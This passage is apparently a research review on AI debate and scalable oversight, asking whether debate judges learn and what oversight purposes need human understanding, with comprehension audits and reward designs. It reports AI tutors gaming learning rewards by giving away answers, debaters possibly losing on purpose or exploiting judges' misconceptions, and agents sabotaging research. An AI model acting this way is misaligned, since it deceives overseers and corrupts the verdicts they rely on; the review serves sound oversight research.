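Hearing from experts can strengthen the illusion. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. Something similar could happen to a debate judge, who reads arguments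 from two systems that both seem to know the subject very well.

Messeri and Crockett are mainly concerned with scientists who use AI in their research. They warn of three illusions, which could also affect debate judges:

- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists may think they understand something because an AI model predicts it accurately. A judge may think they understand the drug because they can tell which debater won.
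- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists may mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. A judge may forget that there could be answers neither debater defended.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists may think that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents every point of view. A judge may think that two debaters provide two independent views, when both are copies of one model and share its mistakes.

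Their article makes an argument about what could happen to science and doesn't measure what has happened. But in debate experiments, judges have already been overconfident when they felt most certain.

### How much can the opponent correct?

The best reply to these worries is that the opponent can correct a falsehood moments after the judge reads it. This is good timing, because Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay or after people have seen the false claim several times.

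Refuting a false claim also works better than leaving it alone, even though the refutation repeats it. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments in which 1,046 people were given false claims about cancer that were then either corrected or left uncorrected. Corrections were highly effective whether they opened with the false claim or put it between two statements of the truth. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* warns that repeating a false claim in a correction can make it more familiar, but in these two experiments the correction did much more good than harm. Refutation texts in science lessons usually help for the same reason.

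An opponent's rebuttal probably helps more than warning judges in advance that one debater is wrong. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found that rebuttals had a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.38) than advance warnings (0.16).

An experiment with AI-written text had a similar result. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave people a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, mostly written by ChatGPT. At 529 words, it was almost as long as one of Carro and colleagues' debate transcripts. The article influenced people's answers about the economy whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or a person. Explaining beforehand why AI can mislead lowered people's trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking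 the article afterwards did, and doing both removed its influence.

A debate judge gets something like both, because they know from the start that one debater may be wrong and then read the opponent's rebuttal. But people in that experiment had little reason to doubt the debunking, whereas a judge doesn't know which debater is honest, so the rebuttal could be the lie. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits and More Effective When Labelled as a Fact-Check* found that corrections worked better with that label than when labelled "scientific disagreement", which is what a debate looks like to the judge.

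The opponent also doesn't need to correct every error. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of the other side's arguments, because this keeps debates short. In the prime-counting debate, Alice could defend her false total of 26 by claiming there are 17 primes up to 50 and 9 from 51 to 100. Both numbers are wrong (the true counts are 15 and 10), but Bob has to dispute only one. If he disputes the 17, he wins, and the judge may be left believing there are 9 primes between 51 and 100.

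A dishonest debater might make five false claims about a drug, and the opponent might spend all its words on the one that is easiest to disprove. This doesn't harm the verdict, but the judge could reasonably take silence about the other four claims as agreement and come away believing them. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has exposed a weaker one, which could make the verdict wrong too.

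Some false claims go unanswered. When both debaters write at the same time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, neither can respond to what the other says in the last turn. And if two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, neither will challenge it.

### Checking quotations

Software can check that a debater's quotation appears in the source, which prevents invented evidence. Irving and colleagues think debate needs a check like this when the judge can't see all the material, because debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the coin. But a debater can still mislead the judge with true evidence.

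In their experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could reveal only real pixels, yet with six pixels revealed, the dishonest debater still won on 11.1% of the images, often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only the white pixels that make up the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a black gap where an 8 would have a line.

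Quotations have the same weakness. A debater can quote a trial's report that tumours shrank, but if the trial had no comparison group, the opponent has no comparison results to quote in reply. Michael and colleagues used software that marked genuine quotations for their human judges, but they didn't compare debates with and without the marks, so it isn't clear how much the checking helped.

### Telling judges the truth afterwards

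Researchers can also debrief judges by telling them the correct answer and which claims were false. Indirect evidence suggests that this works. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, telling people that statements were false reversed the effect of repetition, so people rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones. Feedback at the end of the reading had the largest estimated effect of any method, but this estimate came from only seven results.

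A judge who is told only that the drug works might still believe the false claim about the immune system, which seems consistent with that answer. The debriefing should therefore list the false claims and say what is true instead, because a correction alone can leave a gap in the judge's understanding.

Telling the judge which debater argued for the wrong answer might also help. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, discrediting the source of a false claim made people rely less on the claim, as correcting it did. But the debater with the wrong answer may also have said true things, such as that the drug causes anaemia, and the judge might reject those too.

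In a trial with a delayed test, judges may believe something false for a month before the debriefing, and the delay may make the correction less effective. Researchers could delay the debriefing for only some judges and use topics where a false belief can't hurt anyone.

Debriefing also requires someone who knows the truth. Outside experiments, if judges reach the wrong verdict, nobody may be able to tell them.

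### Asking for an explanation before the verdict

Judges could explain the mechanism in their own words before choosing an answer. This doesn't require anyone to know the truth, and Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest it would reduce false confidence. *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* describes one of their studies, in which people rated their knowledge of flush toilets lower after writing out how one works.

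That is evidence about how well people think they understand, not about whether they make better decisions. A judge who discovers that they can't explain the drug might reread the transcript more carefully, or might report 55% confidence and move on. Explaining could also backfire, because a dishonest debater's account may be easy to repeat fluently, and a judge who has just written a paragraph defending it may be harder to correct.

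## Which purposes of oversight need an overseer who understands?

Training an AI system with debates mainly requires correct verdicts, and the judges don't have to learn about the subject. But people also oversee AI systems by choosing what to ask next, noticing when a question makes no sense, stepping in when something unusual happens, and taking responsibility for the result. These tasks require some understanding, though not always the same kind, and it doesn't necessarily have to come from the debate.

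### Why correct verdicts may be enough

A trained system no longer needs debates, but training it may take an enormous number of verdicts. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, Irving and colleagues imagine one debate per action. They would leave most of the judging to a model that predicts human verdicts, because people may not have time.

They expect this model to need less training data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the model by comparing its judgments with people's on the same debates. Suppose training uses a million debates and people judge a random 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. If the model agrees with people on 95% of these, its rate of agreement across all the debates is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that.

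In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues wrote for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a simulated judge also decides who wins. The argument requires that people aren't systematically wrong about the questions they judge and that the simulation isn't systematically wrong about what people would say. Random mistakes matter much less because they should cancel out over many debates.

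Suppose judges side with the honest debater 60% of the time and their mistakes follow no pattern. Training then still favours honesty. But if many judges believe that a thrown ball carries an upward force from the hand, the honest debater might win only 40% of debates about thrown balls. Training would then reward debaters for arguing for the misconception, and adding more debates wouldn't help. So a developer who cares only about verdicts may still have to teach the judges some physics, or find judges who already know it.

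Some errors will remain even with good judges, so UK AISI limits its argument to low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes can't do much harm. In its example, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time. Developers reset the data centre after each period and keep training the agent through debates while it is in use. If 0.5% of the agent's 1,000 actions are bad, that is about five bad actions, which may be tolerable if sabotaging the research would take fifty. The argument doesn't hold if one bad action could cause a disaster.

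UK AISI would also need a separate argument for the copy of the system that advises developers directly. One risk it lists is that people who rely on that copy too much will get worse at their own work.

### Why overseers may need to understand

If oversight only means approving or rejecting what an AI system does, the overseer doesn't need to understand it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of an AI agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". This could be an honest account of how the agent combined two versions of a file, or just wording that gets a quick approval. The report is more useful if the agent adds that the older version still referred to something the programmers had removed. The supervisor can check that claim, and can also see when the agent should have kept the older version instead.

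Lumbroso turns this into a test of the records that agents leave, in which a second reader studies the record of a decision and predicts what the agent will do if circumstances change. Asking a debate judge questions with changed premises would test the same ability.

People can also seem to oversee a system well when they don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents that produced code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. This is a good reason not to trust overseers just because they are busy and confident. It's weaker evidence that they needed to understand more, because a checklist that named the right test might have helped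 just as much.

Overseers may also have too much to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes users who have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its consequences. People often can't keep up with these demands.

On the other hand, Lumbroso describes overseeing AI systems that built a mobile app for him in a programming language he didn't know. He knew what the app was for, so he could check whether people could use it as he intended. He could read and question the reasons the systems gave for their technical choices, but he couldn't verify them. He offers this as an illustration, not as controlled evidence, but it's a plausible example of useful oversight by someone who understands what a system is for and very little about how it works.

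### What each purpose requires

How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they have to understand and why, as *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues. The table applies this to three things a judge might gain from a debate: knowledge of facts, an understanding of the mechanism behind an answer, and the ability to answer new questions. Its entries come from reasoning about what each task involves, not from an experiment.

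| Purpose | What the overseer has to do | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a system in training | Pick the right answer, without a systematic bias | None of the three, if verdicts are accurate |
| Using one answer in a routine case | Remember the answer and its main conditions | Facts |
| Choosing the next question | See what the answer leaves open | Mechanism |
| Noticing a badly posed question | See that neither answer fits | Mechanism |
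| Handling an unfamiliar case | Apply what they know to something nobody debated | Ability to answer new questions |
| Answering for a decision | Give the reasons, and say what would have changed them | Facts and mechanism |

In a routine case, a doctor who prescribes the cancer drug has to remember that it causes anaemia and order blood tests. The doctor can do this without knowing why it causes anaemia.

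**Choosing the next question** is harder without understanding. Someone who knows that the drug kills tumours that have lost their other means of repair will want to know whether a test can identify these tumours and how often they regain what they lost, but someone who remembers only that the drug works has no particular reason to ask.

Someone who wants to use debate only for verdicts could reply that AI systems can debate this too. UK AISI's plan already includes debates about whether an action is the right next step in a piece of research. But the plan excludes questions that involve value judgements, so people would still have to decide whether a few more months of life are worth severe anaemia, and to do that they would need to know what both options involve.

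**Noticing a badly posed question** also sometimes requires understanding the mechanism. "Does the drug work?" has no good yes-or-no answer if the drug works only on certain tumours. In the original protocol, the systems choose their own answers, so one of them could answer "only on some tumours", but neither can do so when an experimenter assigns "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A judge could agree with the experimenter's answer every time without noticing that the question was badly posed.

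**Unfamiliar cases** are the most demanding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for signs of trouble, which works only if the signs are available and the overseer can interpret them. Suppose a patient becomes severely anaemic the day after the first dose, a case the debate may never have mentioned. A doctor who knows that the drug acts on the bone marrow should suspect another cause, such as bleeding, because red blood cells last for months and a shortage of new ones takes time to show.

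Bowman hopes for a different kind of transfer. He wants to train judges on many subjects where researchers can check the answers, then have them judge debates in much harder and stranger subjects. He says it is a big open question whether this works. A judge might become good at spotting evasive answers in any subject, which would help with verdicts, and still not understand the anaemic patient's case.

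**Answering for a decision** means giving reasons that someone else can challenge. Lumbroso cites a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges treated people with identical risk scores differently along racial lines. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together. Someone who has to answer for approving the cancer drug should be able to say which evidence persuaded them and what would have led them to reject it.

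Even for these purposes, the understanding doesn't have to come from the debate. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* distinguishes understanding from learning, since a person can keep what they already understand without learning anything new. A cancer specialist might learn nothing from a debate and still be an excellent overseer. The need for overseers who understand is therefore at least as much a reason to choose experts, or to teach people beforehand, as it is to use debates to teach. Learning from the debate matters most when no human expert knows the subject, which is also when people most need debate.

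### A minimum level of understanding

Overseers don't need to understand everything, so it would help to know the minimum. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that a person in a particular role has to understand to oversee an AI system meaningfully, and consists of three abilities:

- **Verification:** finding contradictions and unsupported steps, even when the output reads well.
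- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an AI summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or asking for help.

Lin and colleagues think an overseer needs all three abilities, and that being very good at one doesn't make up for lacking another. Debate probably gives judges the most practice in verification. The debaters supply the reasoning, so a judge rarely has to reconstruct it. A judge who must choose one of two answers also can't practise stopping, though Bowman's rule that judges stay at 50–50 until someone makes a complete case would give them some practice.

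People can meet the threshold even if they can't do the whole job without AI. A doctor may use AI for diagnosis, but should be able to list the plausible diagnoses and spot where they contradict the evidence. Lin and colleagues propose testing these skills without AI, for example by having doctors review patient records that contain deliberate errors. Programmers would similarly look for planted bugs.

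If people in a role can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues want institutions to redesign the system, change the human role or give the responsibility to people who can. Otherwise an organisation could keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Likewise, if a debate judge can't tell whether a debater's chemistry is sound, putting the judge's name on the decision doesn't make anyone more accountable for it.

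The most serious objection is that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. Lin and colleagues reply that when a system rarely fails, people get less practice handling failures and will be less prepared for the ones that matter. This is a good reason to expect people's skills to decline, but it doesn't show that a well-practised person would catch more of the rare failures than a second AI system.

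They also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly, rather than gradually, once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue for this but report no experiment that measures the threshold in any job. Without such a measurement, we can't tell whether reading a debate would lift a judge above it.

### The legal duty of human oversight

European law asks for understanding too, but mainly of the AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers high-risk systems such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

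- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

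Someone could satisfy much of this with little knowledge of the subject. For example, a bank employee could know that a system is unreliable for self-employed applicants without knowing what makes a self-employed person likely to repay a loan. Interpreting an output correctly may take more subject knowledge, but the article doesn't specify how much or require a test of the overseer's understanding. Another article does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

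Article 14 also concerns oversight while a system is in use, so a developer couldn't meet this duty just by training the system with debates beforehand, however accurate the verdicts were. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article's wording unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Comprehension audits

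Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, are concerned about companies that use AI to develop more AI. They want to test people's understanding directly and stop work when that understanding is too poor. They note that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, and that Anthropic's definition of leading requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it.

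Auditors independent of the team would choose one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. The contribution might include the work of hundreds of AI agents. After studying it, the auditors would call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral exam. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors would grade what the team understood when it did the work, so last-minute studying wouldn't count.

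No one person has to understand everything. For each important part of the contribution, at least one person has to understand it to the required depth:

| Tier | What it covers | What the auditors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made decisions | Thorough answers, including how the contribution can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | Good knowledge and reasonable care |
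| Limited | The AI model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally understands |

Deep understanding corresponds roughly to knowing the mechanism, and questions about unusual failures also test whether people can apply what they know. The limited tier is a sensible concession, because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. But the audits would then require the least understanding on questions beyond current human knowledge, which is where debate is supposed to help.

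A team can pass, pass on the condition that it fixes certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release, even for internal use, of every system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit keeps failing, the company must suspend the unit's permission to release anything, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individual employees shouldn't face discipline, partly because people who fear punishment have more reason to cheat.

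Bodkin and colleagues studied whether people are paying less attention to code by analysing proposed changes to 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. By the end of that period, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes that showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes.

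The share of changes that a person had formally reviewed held up better. It stayed at about 80% for ordinary contributors' changes without signs of AI use. For 42 accounts that submit very many changes, it fell from about 50% to below 30%. In the collections that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

The fall in comments may come mostly from the growing amount of code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments in both periods, that growth alone would have cut the rate per line to about 35% of its earlier level. So reviewers may be working as hard as ever with far more to read. That still leaves less attention for each line, but it doesn't show how much they understand. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't prove poor comprehension, which is one reason they want audits.

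They have not yet tried the audits at an AI company, but they suggest using them to check whether people who oversee AI with scalable oversight methods still understand the important parts of what they oversee. The audits could include professional debate judges, whose understanding matters more in practice than that of paid volunteers who read one transcript.

### What does understanding cost?

The main argument against requiring understanding is the time it takes. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. Judging a million debates at that speed would take about 183,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 115 people.

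Checking understanding takes much longer than judging a debate. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's time, or about 52 hours per audit, excluding the auditors' initial training. At that rate, the time needed to judge a million debates would be enough for only about 3,500 audits. People could oversee very little if someone had to understand every decision fully before it went ahead.

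Bodkin and colleagues' answer is to audit a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

This gives the number of audits they would need:

| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
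| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If people no longer understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits will almost certainly reveal it. But if only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, it would take 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding one.

Auditing a sample also doesn't reveal what is wrong with the rest. If an AI agent has sabotaged one of 1,000 contributions, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Even then, the team might explain the work well without having noticed the sabotage. The audits test what people understand, so a team can pass with a mistaken conclusion if it can explain its reasoning.

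Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which requires only a sample. Audits could also affect work that the auditors never examine, because teams don't know which contribution will be audited next. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Auditors can improve their chances of finding a loss of understanding by choosing some contributions that look risky, such as those with few signs of human review.

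Developers could sample debates in the same way. A trained model could judge most of them, while a few people with relevant expertise study a random selection closely enough to explain each verdict. This would cost far less than having people understand every debate. It could also reveal common misconceptions that the model had learned from its human judges, such as the one about thrown balls.

A sample of debates would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 debates. That may be acceptable in the low-stakes research that UK AISI describes. If one wrong answer could cause a disaster, neither high average accuracy nor a good understanding of the sample is enough. Someone has to identify the dangerous cases before the system acts on them.

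## How could a debate be changed so that the judge learns more?

Debaters earn reward by winning, so they teach the judge only when teaching helps them win. The most direct way to change this is to also reward them for what the judge learns. Developers could also change the format, for example by letting the judge ask questions or having the debaters work out exactly where they disagree. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from research outside debate, and much of it from experiments that used AI models as the learners.

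### Paying debaters for what the judge learns

Each debater's reward could be

*R* = *a* × *V* + *b* × (post − pre)

where *V* is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses. "Pre" and "post" are the judge's scores, from 0 to 1, on unaided tests before and after the debate, with questions that neither debater has seen. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. If they are equal, raising the judge's score by 10 percentage points is worth as much to a debater as raising its chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

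Suppose a debater can win by pointing out that the cancer drug's trial had no comparison group. If *b* is 0, the debater gains nothing by saying more, but if *b* is larger, it also gains by explaining how the drug works and why it causes anaemia.

However, the game is then no longer zero-sum, because both debaters gain when the judge learns. Suppose an honest explanation from the debater with the wrong answer would raise the judge's test score by 20 points but cut that debater's chance of winning from 40% to 10%. The debater would gain 0.2*b* and lose 0.3*a*, so it would do better to lose on purpose if *b* is more than 1.5 times *a*. That would make verdicts less trustworthy, since a verdict is trustworthy partly because a strong opponent tried to prevent it. If both debaters were mistaken about which answer was right, nobody would argue properly for the correct one. Developers would probably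 have to keep *b* fairly small.

Someone also has to know the answers to the test, so developers could use this reward only on subjects that people already understand. They would have to hope that debaters keep explaining things well on subjects where nobody can mark a test.

A similar reward has had mixed results with people. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used

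*r* = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × learning

where accuracy is whether the person makes the right decision now, learning is whether they later answer a related question correctly without help, and λ sets the balance. People chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For each decision, the software could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help only on request. The researchers used 142 people's decisions to work out which kind of help to give to whom, and then tested the results on two new groups of 316 and 964 people.

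Software built to maximise accuracy reliably improved people's decisions. A version built to maximise learning taught people significantly more than the first only in the smaller experiment, and only if they were less inclined towards effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the test scores gave the software too weak a signal, and that none of the available kinds of help reliably taught people much. Each test in the software's training data had only three questions. The software also couldn't change what an explanation said, whereas a debater could.

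### How debaters could game the test

AI tutors have already earned this kind of reward without teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a tutor on maths problems, with another AI model playing the student. When the reward depended only on whether the student could solve the same problem afterwards, with the conversation still in view, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. A large penalty for poor teaching cut this to 5.4%, but the student's improvement also fell, from 36 percentage points to 21.

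Testing the judge on a new question seems like the obvious solution. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested a simulated student on a variant of each problem, with different numbers or a different story. It also hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could see only what it had written, and based the tutor's reward on the student's normalised gain.

Even then, a tutor with no further rules gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. With a penalty for giving away the solution or saying anything false, the rate fell to 31%, but the student's measured gain hardly changed (0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it). The student improved about as much when it copied the answer as when it worked the answer out, so a reward for learning didn't discourage the tutor from giving answers away.

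These rules would be hard to apply to a debate. Both debaters state their answers at the start, and a debater assigned a wrong answer will almost inevitably say something false. A penalty for falsehoods would make more sense in the original protocol, where debaters choose their own answers.

The timing of the test also affects what a tutor does. In the largest model that Macina and colleagues trained, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% of the tutor's moves to 22%. But the tutor stopped setting independent work, because such work helps only over several problems and the reward covered only one. Similarly, a reward based on a test straight after the debate gives the debater no incentive to help the judge remember the material a month later. Delaying the test by a month would fix this, but developers would have to wait that long for each reward.

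Over thousands of debates, debaters could also learn what the test writers tend to ask, even without seeing the questions. If the questions were like Carro and colleagues', for example, a debater could advise judges to choose whichever option describes the technology as more advanced.

A simple falsehood might even score better than the truth. Suppose a debater says that the cancer drug kills any cell that divides quickly. This claim is easy to remember and correctly predicts that the drug will shrink fast-growing tumours and damage bone marrow. If judges who believe it average eight questions right out of ten, while those who read the true but more complicated explanation average seven, the debater would earn more reward for the falsehood.

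A question about a patient born without the other means of repair would expose the problem, because that patient's slowly dividing cells would also be in danger. But test writers would have to anticipate the falsehood, or read the transcripts and then add questions to catch it.

Simulated students would make this research much cheaper, but they may not learn as people do. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that AI models lack the working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions of human learners. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded a tutor for remarks likely to lead a simulated student to a correct reply, and also calls for research with real students.

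### Questions from the judge

If judges can ask questions, they can get help with whatever is confusing them. For example, the argument about anaemia makes little sense to a judge who doesn't know that bone marrow makes red blood cells. The debaters have a reason to answer clearly if a confused judge might side with the opponent. Some debate experiments have let judges ask questions, but they didn't test whether this helped the judges learn.

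The main problem with offering help only on request is that many people won't ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people less inclined to put effort into thinking were unlikely to request help, so the judges who most need help could receive less of it than others.

The rules of a debate could require the judge to ask at least one question, or they could allow the debaters to question the judge. A debater might ask, "If the drug reaches every cell, why does it harm the bone marrow most?" Answering would require the judge to do some of the reasoning, as the student did when the tutor asked for justifications. A debater would have an incentive to ask leading questions, so the opponent should be able to object to them.

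### Finding the point of disagreement

Debaters may agree about most of a subject but disagree on one point that settles the question, sometimes called the crux. For the cancer drug, the crux might be whether patients whose tumours shrink also live longer. Finding this point could help the judge learn by showing which part of the subject to concentrate on.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol built around this idea. The protocol borrows from human mediation, in which a mediator helps people settle a dispute themselves.

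1. Two AI advisers answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
3. Each decides how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

The researchers used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start. The judges were two weaker AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, not people.

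| Who answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically reliable in 8 of them. But debate was a weak baseline, since tossing a coin between the advisers' original answers would have been right 50% of the time. Always following the better adviser would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, but people may not know which adviser is better. The gain from disagreement resolution averaged 4.3 points with one pair of advisers and 21.3 with the other. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better.

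Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers sincerely try to find the truth. If two advisers agree on a wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, chose the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached agreement. The experiment didn't test learning, but a person who accepted the advisers' conclusion this readily would have little reason to think about the subject.

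Judges might learn more from the crux if they had to answer it before seeing how the advisers settled it. For example, a judge who had said that smaller tumours must mean longer lives could correct that mistake after reading that these tumours grew back within months.

### A closing summary that both sides accept

After a debate, the debaters could write a short list of what they agree on and what they still dispute. Both would check the whole list, so the judge would not have to guess whether silence about a claim meant agreement.

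The nearest published proposal is for conversations with a single AI system. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest, without testing the idea, that the system should finish with a report, like meeting notes, so that people can check what they have understood.

Two opponents would find such a summary much harder to write, because each has a reason to reject any true statement that hurts its case. They might agree only on trivial facts, and they would leave in any mistake they share. The judge could instead write the summary and have both debaters correct it. This would take longer, but the judge would have to put the explanation into their own words and would find out where it was wrong.

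### Training explanations that people can check

Another approach is to train AI systems to write reasoning that is easier to check, a quality that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

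The researchers then trained a model against a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After several rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study that may have been flawed.

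In another pilot study, the researchers rewarded a model only for convincing the verifier, whether or not it was right. They found no significant change in how accurately people judged its solutions. Debate might not make judges more accurate either, because it also rewards convincing them, although it does include an opponent.

Training for legibility made the model less accurate. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the originals (57.0%), compared with only 22.3% for the paper's version of the older method. The study used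 small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

An explanation that is easy to check doesn't necessarily teach much. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. People checking primary school maths also have little to learn about it. A judge could confirm each line of a calculation about the cancer drug's dose and still not know why the dose matters. But a judge might spend less effort deciphering the arguments of a debater with this training, and so have more left for thinking about the subject.

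### Keeping track of what the judge doesn't know

Kim and colleagues want AI systems to help people understand them by adapting explanations to each person, as a good teacher does. They call this approach agentic interpretability. The system would hold a conversation, keep track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and offer explanations without waiting for questions. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and choose puzzles to match. Kim and colleagues suggest testing what people have learned by asking them to predict the system's behaviour on new examples.

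Some AI tutors already use a similar idea. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge model scores a tutor on criteria such as accuracy, adaptive teaching and not giving away the answer, and considers how the student's understanding changes during the conversation.

An honest debater that knew the judge's misconceptions could correct them, much as contrastive explanations address a likely mistake. But a dishonest debater could exploit them, for example by building its whole case on the judge's belief that smaller tumours always mean longer lives. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative system and may be unsuitable for deceptive ones. A safer design might use a third system, with no stake in the verdict, to identify what the judge doesn't understand and ask both debaters to explain it.

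### Reading time or learning

Most of these changes take more of the judge's time, which debate researchers usually try to save. A judge who reads 240 words a minute can read 24 transcripts of 600 words in an hour. If the debaters reduce each dispute to a 60-word crux, the same judge can read 240 cruxes in an hour.

In the short version, the judge might read only that the drug's trial had no comparison group and that both debaters accept this would settle the question. The judge can then reach a verdict in 15 seconds, but the 540 words left out would have explained the repair enzyme, the tumour's missing means of repair and the cause of the anaemia.

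Disagreement resolution shows that a judge may need very little of a discussion to reach a verdict. If GPT-4o-mini had skipped the discussion and copied the agreed answer in the 607 cases where the advisers agreed, only two of its verdicts would have changed. Removing the discussion would have saved nearly all the reading, but a human judge would have lost everything they might have learned from it.

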